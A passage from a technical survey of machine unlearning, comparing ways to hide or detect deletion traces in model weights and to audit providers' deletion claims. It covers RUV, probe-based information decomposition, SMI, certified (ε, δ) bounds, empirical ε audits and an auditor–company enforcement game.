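stays constant for every hidden neuron, where $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ are its incoming and outgoing weights. In the two-weight network this quantity is 4 − 9 = −5. After the doubling and halving it is 16 − 2.25 = 13.75. Real training takes finite steps and often shrinks the weights slightly as it goes, so the quantity drifts, but a sudden jump in many neurons would be hard to explain as training.

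A jump would not prove that the developer deleted anything. Researchers also use teleportation to speed up training, and someone hiding a watermark would leave the same sign. A developer could also rescale the neurons at random before every release, which takes almost no computation, so that every version would jump whether or not it followed a deletion. *WARP* does not test whether an observer can detect the displacement. Its stated aim is to protect forgotten examples, not to make the unlearned model indistinguishable from a retrained one.

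### Two different observers

Small drift and displacement seem like contradictory advice, but they protect against different observers.

| | Watches for an unusual update | Subtracts two snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| Already knows about the unlearning? | No | Yes |
| Wants to learn | Whether a deletion happened | What the developer deleted |
| Effect of small drift | The update looks more ordinary | The difference may consist mostly of the forget gradient |
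| Effect of displacement | The update stands out, unless all updates are displaced | The forget gradient is harder to isolate, unless the attacker undoes the move |

Suppose an ordinary update moves the weights by 1 unit. An unlearning update of 0.8 units entirely along the forget gradient passes a size check, but its cosine similarity with that gradient is 1. Adding a displacement of 25 units at right angles to the gradient lowers the similarity to about 0.03, but makes the update 25 times the size of an ordinary one.

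In federated learning, the server can be both observers at once. Displacement is also impractical for a client, because the server averages its weights with other clients' weights, and averaging two models that compute the same function can produce a model that computes a different one. For example, if one client sends (2, 3) and another sends the equivalent (4, 1.5), the average is (3, 2.25), and the output for $x = 1$ becomes 6.75 instead of 6. Displacement therefore suits a developer who publishes whole models.

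To satisfy both observers, an update would need an ordinary size and only a small component along the forget gradient. A developer could try spreading the unlearning over many rounds of normal training. If each round moves the weights by 1 unit in an unrelated direction and by 0.1 units along the forget gradient, the update's similarity to that gradient is only about 0.1 in any one round. But the unrelated movements partly cancel, while the forgetting adds up. After 100 rounds, each totals about 10 units, and an observer who subtracts the first version from the last finds a similarity of about 0.7. Real training directions are not independent from round to round, so the figures would differ, but an observer who kept an old version could still detect unlearning that is hidden from someone comparing consecutive versions.

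## Checking a provider's claim against the model's internal representations

An unlearning trace can reveal a deletion that a developer wants to hide, but it also gives the person who requested the deletion, or a regulator checking on their behalf, evidence that the provider acted. If a model has no trace, the provider may have done nothing. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) proposes a test called Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV), which looks for this evidence in a model's hidden states instead of its answers.

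### Why the answers are weak evidence

A provider can make a model's outputs look unlearned while leaving its internal representations unchanged. Zhou and colleagues tested false claims of this kind against three checks that use only outputs: accuracy on the forget set, a membership inference attack, and a comparison of the model's probabilities before and after the claimed unlearning. Between 94% and 99.6% of the false claims passed, depending on the check and the dataset.

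A cleverer statistic would not solve this. Let $P$ be the distribution of everything the verifier sees, meaning all its questions and the model's answers, when the provider has really unlearned. Let $Q$ be the distribution when the claim is false. For any test based on this record,

$$\left|\Pr_P[\text{accept}] - \Pr_Q[\text{accept}]\right| \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same event. If TV is 0.02, a test that accepts 95% of genuine claims must also accept at least 93% of false ones.

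Even full access to the weights does not always reveal whether data was deleted. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, point out that different datasets can produce the same model. In the toy example, the customers' values of 2, 4, 6 and 20 average 8. If a fifth customer with the value 8 joins and later asks for deletion, the average stays at 8, so an honest deletion leaves no trace. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a provider can only prove that it used a particular algorithm. RUV provides weaker evidence than a proof, because it relies on the removal of many examples changing how a real network represents them, which usually happens but is not guaranteed.

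### What the verifier receives and measures

The verifier gets the original model, the submitted model and the forget set, along with an equal number of retained examples as controls and up to 10,000 reference examples. It has grey-box access, meaning that it runs both models in software that exposes their hidden states but not their weights, gradients or training logs. It then computes four measures for every forgotten and control example.

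1. Which units activate. Suppose units 1, 2, 3 and 4 have positive values in the original model, and units 1, 2 and 5 in the submitted one. The models share two of the five units that appear in either list, an overlap of 0.4, so the change is 0.6. The verifier repeats this for the strongest tenth of the units and averages the two results.
2. How far the representation moves. This is the cosine distance between the two hidden states. If a state changes from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the cosine similarity is 0.96 and the distance is 0.04.
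3. Whether its neighbours change. The verifier finds the ten reference examples most similar to the photograph in each model. If six appear in both lists, the lists contain fourteen different examples in total, the overlap is 6/14, and the change is 0.57.
4. Whether it keeps its place among similar examples. The verifier measures how close the photograph is to the nearest reference example of its class, and ranks this against the same figure for the reference examples themselves. If a picture of a horse ranks above 70% of them in the original model and above only 40% in the submitted one, the drop is 0.30.

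The last two measures can disagree. If a photograph loses its old neighbours but gains new ones that are just as close, the third measure rises and the fourth does not.

The useful layers depend on whether the request is to remove a whole class or individual samples. Removing a class reorganises the last representation before the classifier, so RUV uses only that one for class requests. Traces of individual samples are spread over the earlier layers, so RUV averages over those for sample requests. When Zhou and colleagues used the last representation for sample requests too, accuracy fell from 95.7% to 74.2%.

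### Subtracting general drift

Almost any update moves a model's hidden states, so movement on the forget set proves little by itself. The verifier therefore subtracts the average change on the controls:

$$G_j = \operatorname{mean}_{D_f} S_j(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{D'_r} S_j(x).$$

Here $S_j(x)$ is measure $j$ for example $x$, rescaled so that no layer dominates, and $D'_r$ is the set of controls. If ordinary fine-tuning moves the forgotten photographs and the controls equally, say by 0.25 each, the gap is zero regardless of the size of the update. If the forgotten photographs move by 0.30 and the controls by 0.25, the gap is 0.05, and the verifier has to decide whether that is larger than chance would produce.

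For sample requests, the verifier picks controls from the same classes as the forgotten examples, because the representations of cat pictures may move more than those of truck pictures whatever the provider deletes. It can't do this for class requests, since the retain set has no examples of the deleted class. Leaving out the controls reduced accuracy from 99.1% to 84.2% for class requests and from 95.7% to 77.4% for sample requests.

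### From four gaps to one decision

RUV uses a permutation test to find out how large a gap can arise by chance. It pools the forgotten and control examples, shuffles their "forgotten" and "control" labels, and recomputes the gaps.

Suppose two forgotten photographs score 5 and 4 on one measure and two controls score 2 and 1. The real gap between the averages is 4.5 − 1.5 = 3. There are six ways to label two of the four photographs "forgotten", and they give gaps of 3, 1, 0, 0, −1 and −3. These gaps have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.8, so the real gap has a standardised score of about 1.6. Chance alone would produce a gap this large one time in six, so four photographs are too few for a test at the 5% level. Real requests have too many possible labellings to list, so RUV draws 1,000 at random.

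This gives four standardised scores, and RUV compares the second largest with a threshold. Say the threshold is 1.8 and the scores are 4.1, 2.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The second largest is 2.9, so RUV accepts the claim. With scores of 4.1, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2, it would reject the claim because only one score exceeds the threshold.

RUV uses the same shuffles to set the threshold. It takes the second-largest score from each shuffle and picks the level that only 5% of those scores exceed. Each shuffle applies to all four measures at once, because the measures tend to rise and fall together. Shuffling them separately lowered accuracy by about three points.

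Requiring two measures to agree makes sense because unlearning methods differ in which measures they affect most. For sample requests, a method called SSD, which dampens the weights most important to the forget set, scored 1.0 on activation changes and 2.0 on the loss of place among similar examples. Amnesiac unlearning scored 2.1 and 1.7. Using the smallest of the four scores instead lowered accuracy on these requests to 86.4%, and using the largest lowered it to 90.1%.

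### What RUV accepts and rejects

Zhou and colleagues tested image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and FaceScrub, a face dataset. The provider removed either one class or a tenth of the training examples, by full retraining, SISA or one of four approximate methods. RUV accepted 98.9% of genuine deletions for class requests and 94.9% for sample requests. It rejected 99.5% and 99.8% of false claims, respectively. The output-based checks rejected at most 5.1% and 3.6% of false claims, and a gradient-based check rejected 16% and 80%.

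The high rejection rates are less impressive than they look, because the false claims left the audited hidden states unchanged. All four measures should therefore have been exactly zero, and RUV's rule would have rejected every false claim. The paper does not explain why RUV accepted a few.

Other tests were harder, because the provider really did change the model:

| What the provider did | Accepted, class request | Accepted, sample request |
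|---|---|---|
| Retrained without any of the requested data | 99.6% | 96.1% |
| Retrained without 75% of it | 84.2% | 64.7% |
| Retrained without 25% of it | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| Retrained on everything | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Continued training on all the data | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Unlearned other examples instead | 2.4% | 6.3% |
| Trained further on the requested data | 3.2% | 7.1% |

The rows for retraining on everything and for continued training add a comparison that Chen and colleagues' language-model experiments lacked. These rows show that RUV responds to the deletion and not just to any further training. But a provider who skips a quarter of the requested data will usually pass the check.

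The last row is harder to interpret because three of the four measures register change in any direction, including change that strengthens the model's memory of the data. RUV probably rejected most of these models because they already classified the photographs almost perfectly, so further training had little left to change. A larger change aimed at the same photographs might pass the check without removing anything. Zhou and colleagues do not test a provider who tries to forge the right internal changes, but they argue that doing so would be uneconomical, since the provider would first need a properly unlearned model to imitate.

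### Limits of a positive result

Zhou and colleagues count a deletion as genuine if the provider ran one of the six procedures on the right data, however well the procedure worked. After SSD was used to remove a class from the CIFAR-10 models, they still classified 12.8% of that class's photographs correctly, compared with 1.5% after retraining. RUV accepted 98.4% of the SSD models. It therefore checks whether the provider carried out a deletion, and its verdict gives little information about how much of the data's influence is left.

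The trace of any single example is also faint. For sample requests, the four standardised scores after full retraining averaged only 2.0 to 2.2, even though a request on CIFAR-10 covered 5,000 photographs. With 5,000 photographs in each group, a score of 2.1 corresponds to a gap of about 0.04 standard deviations. When the request covered only 1% of the CIFAR-10 data, about 500 photographs, accuracy fell to 80.6%. The paper does not test one person's request to delete a few photographs.

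An honest provider could also fail the check by retraining from new random weights. In the experiments, retraining began from the same starting weights as the original model. With different starting weights, unit 100 in one model has no relation to unit 100 in the other. The first two measures compare the models unit by unit, so they might show a large change for every example, deleted or not. The other two do not depend on how the units are numbered and might still be enough, but nobody has reported testing this.

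RUV has been shown to work only on image classifiers, across seven architectures including one transformer. The verifier must also trust that the provider deploys the model it submits, since a provider could submit an unlearned model for the audit and keep serving the original to customers. A provider that refuses to hand over both models could offer evidence it has computed itself, but the verifier would then have to check that computation.

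Giving an auditor this access is risky because someone with the models from before and after a deletion can run the attacks that expose deleted and retained records. In *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026) describe the distrust between owner and auditor as mutual, because a dishonest owner can falsify evidence and a curious auditor can infer private facts about the training data.

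### Measuring what a language model still holds

Other audits from 2026 try to measure how much of the forgotten data's influence remains. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from a model's hidden states whether a text belongs to the forget set. Probes could still pick out forget-set texts after every major unlearning method tested.

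To measure how much of this information unlearning removed, they compare the original model's hidden states, $B$, with the unlearned model's, $U$. If $Y$ records whether a text is in the forget set, the information that the original model holds about $Y$ splits into two parts:

$$I(Y;B) = I_{\text{unique}} + I_{\text{shared}}.$$

The unique part is available only from the original model and counts as unlearned. The shared part is available from both models and counts as residual knowledge. Estimating the shared part involves training one probe on each model and requiring the two to make the same predictions. If half the texts are from the forget set, knowing whether a text is one of them is worth 1 bit. Residual knowledge is that 1 bit minus the probes' loss. Probes that can only guess have a loss of 1 bit, so the residual knowledge is zero. A loss of 0.59 bits would give 0.41 bits of residual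 knowledge.

These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the fictional authors of TOFU, in bits:

| Method | Unlearned | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retraining | – | 0.002 | – |

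The order was the same for Gemma and Qwen models. Residual knowledge also predicted which models would recover forgotten material after further training. The correlation on Llama was 0.60, compared with 0.41 for a membership inference score.

By definition, each sum should equal the information in the original model, which is the same for every method, but the sums range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits, so the estimates contain errors. The ranking may still be right, but a difference of a tenth of a bit means little. RMU's first place is also surprising, because hidden states pushed towards a random vector should be easy for a probe to recognise. Zhong and Raghunathan also recovered most of the score that another RMU model had lost, although that model had unlearned hazardous biology rather than fictional authors.

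### Estimating the share that looks unseen

*SMI* (Statistical Membership Inference; Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness in using membership attacks as audits. These attacks learn to separate training data from unseen data, but unlearned examples may resemble neither. If an attack fails on them, an auditor may wrongly conclude that the model has forgotten them.

Their method treats the forget set's features, taken from inside the model or from its outputs, as a mixture:

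$$F_{\text{forget}} \approx (1-\rho)\,F_{\text{member}} + \rho\,F_{\text{unseen}}.$$

The auditor estimates $\rho$, the share of the forget set that looks unseen. With a single feature that averages 10 for retained examples, 4 for unseen ones and 5 for the forget set, $\rho$ is $(10 - 5)/(10 - 4) = 5/6$, or 83%. The real method uses many features and compares how they vary together, and a more accurate version, SMI-M, compares the distributions in greater detail. The auditor needs examples of retained and unseen data, but no original model or shadow models. One audit took about 4 seconds, while training a single shadow model took 41 minutes.

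If the forget set averaged −2 in this example, $\rho$ would be 200%, but a share can't exceed 100%. A membership attack would only label the forget set as unseen. Sun and colleagues report that forged unlearning can push the estimate far above 1,000%, and suggest treating such values as a warning. However, their published formula limits $\rho$ to between 0 and 100%, so an auditor who applied it as written could mistake the forgery for perfect forgetting.

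On image classifiers, SMI-M's estimates for full retraining were between 90% and 94%, where the correct value is 100%. Its estimates for the approximate methods were much lower: 62% to 78% for SCRUB, 55% to 69% for fine-tuning, and 33% to 45% for a method based on Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. The estimates became stable at around 20 forgotten examples per class, so this audit also cannot check a single record.

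### Where the audits disagree

In *Auditing Machine Unlearning*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested ten unlearning methods on six datasets. Their audit is inspired by "proof of ignorance", a demonstration that a model lacks certain knowledge. It requires no retrained model for comparison and no changes to the original training. They found that retraining and fine-tuning can both work, but that "de-optimisation" methods, which presumably include gradient ascent, damage the model without making it forget. Methods based on Fisher information or the Hessian (the curvature of the loss) also fail, even when they come with a formal certificate.

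| Method | RUV accepts (class, sample) | SMI-M: share that looks unseen | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.5%, 96.0% | 90–94% | Can work |
| Fine-tuning | Not tested | 55–69% | Can work |
| SCRUB | 99.1%, 95.2% | 62–78% | No separate result in the summary |
| Fisher-based methods | 98.2%, 93.7% (SSD) | 33–45% | Fail |

All three audits support retraining, as does the information-decomposition audit. The clearest conflict is over Fisher-based methods, which RUV nearly always accepts. SSD also uses Fisher information, but it may not be the method the other teams tested. Both verdicts can also be right, since a provider may faithfully carry out a procedure that leaves much of the data's influence in place.

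The disagreement over fine-tuning is harder to resolve. The result may depend on how long the provider trains, because a model gradually loses old examples as it fits others. It may also depend on the audit's pass mark, since a score of 60% could count as partial success or as failure.

Even audits of the same kind can rank unlearning methods differently. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) found that the ranking changes with the membership attack used to evaluate them. Researchers could learn how much of the conflict comes from the audits themselves by running every audit on the same unlearned models, along with a test that bounds ε, the formal measure of distance from retraining.

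## Statistical tests of how far unlearning differs from retraining

Audits that measure different things can give conflicting results for the same unlearning method. Certified unlearning offers a common scale. The developer proves a limit on how well any test can distinguish the method's models from retrained ones.

### A limit on every possible test

An unlearning method is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every forget set and every collection of models $T$,

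$$\Pr[\text{unlearned model} \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained model} \in T] + \delta,$$

and the same holds with the two models swapped. The probabilities come from the randomness in training and unlearning, such as noise that the method adds to the weights. With ε and δ both zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact.

Since $T$ can be any collection, let it contain every model that some test flags as unlearned. The probability on the left is then the test's detection rate, and the one on the right is its false-alarm rate on retrained models:

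$$\text{detection rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-alarm rate} + \delta.$$

Swapping the models gives a second limit. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, state both in terms of false alarms and missed detections. These are the limits for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate when δ is zero:

| ε | First limit on detection | Second limit on detection |
|---|---|---|
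| 0.1 | 5.5% | 14.0% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 65.1% |
| 2 | 36.9% | 87.1% |
| 3 | over 100% | 95.3% |

The lower figure in each row applies. With ε = 1, even the best test misses at least 86% of unlearned models. With ε = 3, a test could detect 95% of them, so the guarantee is of little use.

Attacks on uncertified methods show roughly how large ε would have to be to cover them. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* reports an attack on a gradient-ascent method. With false alarms limited to 1%, it detected at least 20% of the targeted forgotten photographs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and up to 54% of targeted seven-token sequences from Wikipedia text. The attack compares models that unlearned an example with models that never saw it but unlearned other data. Under a certificate, each kind would be within ε of a retrained model, so the two would be within 2ε of each other.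 If δ is zero, a detection rate 54 times the false-alarm rate requires an ε of at least 2.0, and one 20 times as high requires at least 1.5, ignoring sampling error. The study deliberately targeted strongly memorised examples, whose detectability would be hidden in an average over random ones. A certificate has to cover these examples because it applies to every forget set.

The certificate does not cover an observer who also has the original model. Comparing predictions before and after a deletion can expose the deleted record even when ε is zero.

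### Guessing which data an algorithm forgot

A proof gives an upper limit on ε, but it may rest on assumptions that fail in practice, and most methods have no proof at all. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, approach the problem from the other side. Their audit estimates a lower bound, a value that the algorithm's true ε exceeds with 95% confidence. It works as follows:

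1. The auditor divides a pool of candidate data into batches and picks half of them at random.
2. The algorithm trains a model on the retain set plus the chosen batches, then unlearns those batches. The other half of the pool plays no part.
3. The auditor queries the unlearned model and guesses which batches it has forgotten and which it never saw. The auditor can abstain on doubtful ones.
4. The auditor repeats this with new random choices and counts the correct guesses, or hits.

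The auditor first does many practice runs and fits bell curves to the model's confidence on forgotten and never-used examples, as in the black-box attack used to test WARP. The auditor also knows the starting weights and the order of the training data, which makes the test stricter.

If unlearning were perfect, the random choice would leave no trace and the auditor would be right half the time. Under a certificate with δ = 0, any two choices lead to models within 2ε of each other. If there are $N$ equally likely choices, the auditor's chance of naming the right one is therefore at most

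$$\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{e^{2\varepsilon} + N - 1}.$$

If three of six batches were forgotten, an auditor trying to identify them has 20 possible sets to choose from. Blind guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and an ε of 1 allows a success rate of at most 28%. An auditor who succeeded 80% of the time would have evidence that ε is about 2.2, before accounting for chance. The actual audit extends this reasoning to partly correct guesses.

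### The bounds for different algorithms

Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited four unlearning methods that lack a valid guarantee. They tested them on a small image network trained on CIFAR-100 and a text model trained on Shakespeare. For CIFAR-100 they used two kinds of forget set, one chosen at random and one whose classes largely differed from those of the retained photographs.

| Method | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, different classes | Shakespeare |
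|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Alternating ascent and descent | 100 | 0 | 13.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.2 |

The Hessian-based update has a proof, but the proof assumes a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which neural networks don't have. The method had the highest bound of all. For some of the other methods, accuracy would have been a weaker warning sign. After gradient ascent, the image network correctly classified 59% of the randomly chosen forgotten photographs, compared with 54% of new ones.

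A bound of 80 is very large ($e^{80}$ has 35 digits) because it describes how well the auditor can recognise the whole pattern of deletions. Small leaks from thousands of photographs add up to overwhelming evidence about the pattern, while the evidence about any one photograph may remain weak. The auditor made 3,000 guesses about single photographs in each run, and by the formula, a bound of 80 corresponds to about 66% correct guesses. Bounds from different set-ups are hard to compare. On Shakespeare, with 100 guesses about passages of text, a bound of only 16 corresponds to about 88% correct guesses.

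Sarmasarkar and colleagues also audited two certified methods on CIFAR-100. Model clipping repeatedly limits the length of the weight vector and adds noise, then fine-tunes on the retain set. Its lower bound was about zero in every setting. Rewind-to-delete returns to an earlier version of the model, trains it on the retain set and adds noise. Its bounds were also very small. They conclude that certified methods are sharply separated from uncertified ones.

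The separation is less clear than it looks, because the two groups had different audits. For the uncertified methods on CIFAR-100, each batch was a single photograph. For model clipping, the auditor used six batches of 750 over 100 runs. Even if the auditor had identified the right batches in every run, the formula above would give a bound of only about 3.2, so this audit could not have produced a figure like 80. In a separate test with batches of 500, even gradient ascent scored only 1.3. Sarmasarkar and colleagues reasonably chose large batches because certified methods leak too little about small ones, but this choice rules out a direct comparison of the numbers.

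The proof for rewind-to-delete requires every training step to use the whole dataset. The model trained this way classified only about 4% of photographs correctly, so it also had little to forget.

A low bound may also mean that the audit is weak. The bound for model clipping was about zero even with so little noise that its certified ε was 100,000, which is too high to limit anything in practice. On two simpler problems with convex losses, the bounds were at most 2.3 and 11.1 for methods with a certified ε of 100. These gaps mean that either the proofs overstate the leak or the audit misses much of it.

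A high bound doesn't necessarily disprove a certificate either, because the audit assumes that δ is zero, while certificates based on added noise usually allow a small positive δ. The team derived a version for positive δ, but it becomes useless with thousands of batches, even at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Strictly speaking, the Hessian-based method's bound of 142.5 therefore rules out only a guarantee with δ = 0, not the one its developers proved for convex losses.

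The audit tests an algorithm by running it repeatedly, so it cannot verify a particular model already in use. The six-batch version requires 1,000 practice runs and 100 real ones, each with its own training and unlearning, which would be impossible for a large language model. A provider could also choose an algorithm with an excellent score and never apply it to a customer's data. Checking whether the provider applied it requires a test of the submitted model, such as RUV.

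### A game in which retraining always scores perfectly

Ordinary membership attacks are poor measures of unlearning because they can seem to succeed even against a retrained model, for instance if the forget set contains easier photographs than the test set. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, correct for this with the unlearning sample inference game. A challenger divides the data into a retain set, a forget set and an equally large test set, trains a model on the first two, and then unlearns the forget set. The adversary sees the unlearned model and examples from either the forget set or the test set, and guesses which set they came from. The adversary's advantage is the difference between how often they answer "forget set" for examples from the forget set and for examples from the test set, averaged over all possible divisions of the data.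 Each example is as likely to be in one set as in the other, so any bias cancels and the advantage against retraining is exactly zero. In practice, two divisions are enough if the forget and test sets swap places. If an attack labels 60% of the easier photographs and 50% of the harder ones as forgotten, its advantage against retraining is 0.1 in one division and −0.1 in the other.

A method's score is 1 minus the best adversary's advantage. On CIFAR-10, retraining scored 0.99, SSD 0.89 and gradient ascent 0.63. Leaving the model unchanged scored 0.59, which Tu and colleagues attribute partly to weak attacks, so the scores are better for ranking methods than for certifying them. Tu and colleagues also prove that a certificate limits the adversary's advantage, but with δ = 0 the limit reaches 1 once ε is about 1.1, and then it no longer rules anything out.

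### When a regulator has to pay for inspections

If strong unlearning is hard to distinguish from retraining, a regulator who wants to punish weak unlearning has to decide how much checking is worthwhile. *Governing AI Forgetting* treats this as a game between an auditor and a company. The company chooses ε. A smaller ε reduces its model's accuracy, and the reduction grows with the square of the share of training data that people ask it to delete. The auditor chooses the number of inspections, $m$, each of which costs $c$. If the company fails any inspection, it pays a fine, $p$, and has to unlearn properly.

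Lin and colleagues assume that every inspection uses the best test the certificate allows and that inspections are independent. Ignoring false alarms, each one misses with probability $e^{-\varepsilon}$, so the chance of catching the company is

$$1 - e^{-m\varepsilon}.$$

A stronger guarantee, meaning a smaller ε, makes the company harder to catch. An auditor who inspects once catches it 95% of the time when ε = 3 but less than 10% of the time when ε = 0.1, where reaching 95% takes 30 inspections.

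The auditor keeps the fines, and its best number of inspections for a given ε is $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{p\varepsilon}{c}$. If ε is below $c/p$, inspecting costs more than it earns and the auditor stays at home. This table uses a fine of 20 and a cost of 1 per inspection:

| Company's ε | Average number of inspections | Chance of a fine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 50% |
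| 0.14 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 95% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 98% |

The game has exactly one equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side wants to change alone. At this equilibrium, the auditor always inspects and the company never ignores deletion requests completely. As requests increase, the company unlearns less thoroughly to protect its model's accuracy. If fines are high, the auditor eventually carries out fewer inspections, because the weaker unlearning is easier to detect. Lin and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that it is consistent with recent reductions in audits in China.

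The effect is small in their example, a classifier of handwritten digits. With the same fine and cost as in the table, their equation gives about 6.2 inspections when people delete 2% of the data, 7.4 at 5%, and 7.1 at 25%.

They also compare secret inspection plans with published ones. An auditor that announces the number of inspections always gets a higher payoff than one that keeps it secret. But if the auditor cares mainly about revenue, it commits to fewer inspections, and the company unlearns less thoroughly.

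The assumption that inspections are independent is hard to reconcile with the definition of certified unlearning. Thirty checks of one model amount to a single, more complicated test, and the certificate limits how well any test can tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. With ε = 0.1 and no false alarms, the thirty checks together can catch the company at most 9.5% of the time. The formula for $m$ inspections would apply only if each inspection used a freshly trained and unlearned model. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that checks of the same model may make correlated errors, and leave the problem to future work.

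False alarms also matter, because if each inspection wrongly fails 5% of perfectly retrained models and the inspections are independent, about 30% of those models would fail at least one of seven inspections. In the model of enforcement, a company also pays a fine for any detected difference from retraining, however small. In the simulation, a company that fails has to reach an ε of 0.1, but according to the table, a company already at that level would still pay the fine half the time. A real regulator would have to decide how much difference the law tolerates and design the test around that limit.

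### Slightly altered inputs

In Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, the objection is that models can look alike on the forgotten examples and still differ on near copies of them. Add a little noise to a forgotten photograph, too little for a person to notice, and the unlearned model may still recognise it when a retrained model does not. They call this residual knowledge and measure it with the ratio

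$$\frac{\Pr[\text{unlearned model labels the altered photograph correctly}]}{\Pr[\text{retrained model labels it correctly}]}.$$

If the unlearned model recognises 80 of 100 noisy copies and the retrained model 50, the ratio is 1.6. On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of forgotten photographs showed residual knowledge under very small changes. Because of such residual knowledge, a face-recognition payment system might still accept a slightly altered picture of a person who has withdrawn from it.

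This is a good argument against tests that use only the original photographs. One method, based on a linear approximation of the network, scored close to retraining on the usual accuracy and membership measures but still had a ratio above 1.

It is a weaker argument against certified unlearning. An altered photograph is just another question to put to the model, so a test that uses it has to obey the detection limit. Hsu and colleagues accept that the guarantee survives any further processing of the model. Their theorems concern rare exceptions, whose probability is proportional to δ:

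$$\frac{2\delta}{1-e^{-\varepsilon}}.$$

This value is about 3 in 100,000 when ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, and zero when δ = 0. The theorem that disagreement is "inevitable" also assumes the two models already disagree on at least half of all possible inputs.

The experiments also lack a useful comparison between models retrained with different random choices, which would disagree about some noisy photographs too. Hsu and colleagues compare the retrained model with itself, which makes its ratio 1 by definition, so their main results don't show how much of the difference is ordinary variation between training runs.

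Their remedy, RURK, fine-tunes the model on the retain set while penalising it for recognising altered versions of forgotten photographs. On CIFAR-10, it was the closest to retraining of the nine methods they compared, by a small margin. But RURK misclassified 14.6% of the forgotten photographs, compared with 9.5% for the retrained model, and an observer could look for these extra errors. The method can push the ratio below 1 but can't aim for exactly 1, because the developer has no retrained model to compare with. Extending the penalty to larger alterations also makes the loss less smooth, which weakens the guarantee that noisy training can provide and can mean a larger ε.

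### Whether retraining is the right standard

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*. They argue that resembling a retrained model is the wrong goal because people care about what a model produces, and that developers should give guarantees about its outputs instead.

Similar weights do not ensure similar behaviour. Reversing the signs of some first-layer weights in five image networks changed the weights by at most 2%, yet accuracy fell by between 12% and 82%. This is a sound objection to measuring unlearning by the distance between weights. But the certified definition limits how much the probability of any set of models, including sets defined by their outputs, can differ between unlearning and retraining. If 1% of retrained models would reveal someone's address, a certificate with ε = 0.1 and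 δ = 0 allows at most 1.1% of unlearned models to do so. With ε = 3 it allows up to 20%, so the objection is stronger against weak certificates.

Their second point builds on work by Thudi and colleagues showing that different datasets can produce the same model. A provider could show a customer a complete training log that excludes the customer's data, even though training on that data could have produced the same sequence of weights. This undermines the log as evidence of deletion, but does not make a real deletion less valuable.

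A retrained model can still do what someone complained about. An image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, none of them showing SpongeBob SquarePants, still drew the character on request. A retrained model can also keep some knowledge of the forget set. In an ImageNet test, retraining reduced accuracy on the forget set from 84% to 33%. Alkhatib and colleagues then had each model return a set of possible labels, designed to include the right one 95% of the time. The sets missed the right label for about 6% of photographs in the forget set before retraining and 8% afterwards, though an uncertain model can keep its miss rate low by listing more labels.

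They propose two conditions in place of similarity to retraining:

$$\Pr[\text{acceptable output on retained data}] \ge 1-\alpha, \qquad \Pr[\text{unacceptable output on forgotten data}] \ge \beta.$$

"Acceptable" here means the output passes a test the developer chose, such as giving the correct label. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.99, the model must pass on at least 95% of retained cases and fail on at least 99% of forgotten ones. A developer can check both figures on sample data, without a retrained model.

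Alkhatib and colleagues respond to three objections. The first is that controlling outputs may not satisfy privacy law, which concerns how an organisation processes personal data. They reply that unlearning has other purposes, and that separate research should protect the weights against attackers who try to extract data. The second is that the developer has to specify the harm in advance, which they consider an advantage because it makes the goal explicit. The third is that the guarantee may fail if users ask different questions from those in the sample, especially if they deliberately probe for forgotten material. Alkhatib and colleagues accept this limitation and point to statistical methods for data that changes.

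The right standard depends on the request. If the aim is to prevent a model from producing dangerous knowledge or a copyrighted character, it hardly matters whether a retrained model would behave the same way. Someone who withdraws consent for the use of their medical record wants it to stop influencing the model, and a model retrained without the record is a more direct standard for that.

Output control can also conflict with hiding the deletion, because a model's failures on forgotten cases can show an observer what the developer removed, as refusals did in the experiments by Au and colleagues. Alkhatib and colleagues warn that a fixed response to every forgotten input would make those inputs easy to identify, but their two conditions do not rule out subtler patterns.

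## Giving proof of deletion while hiding it from users

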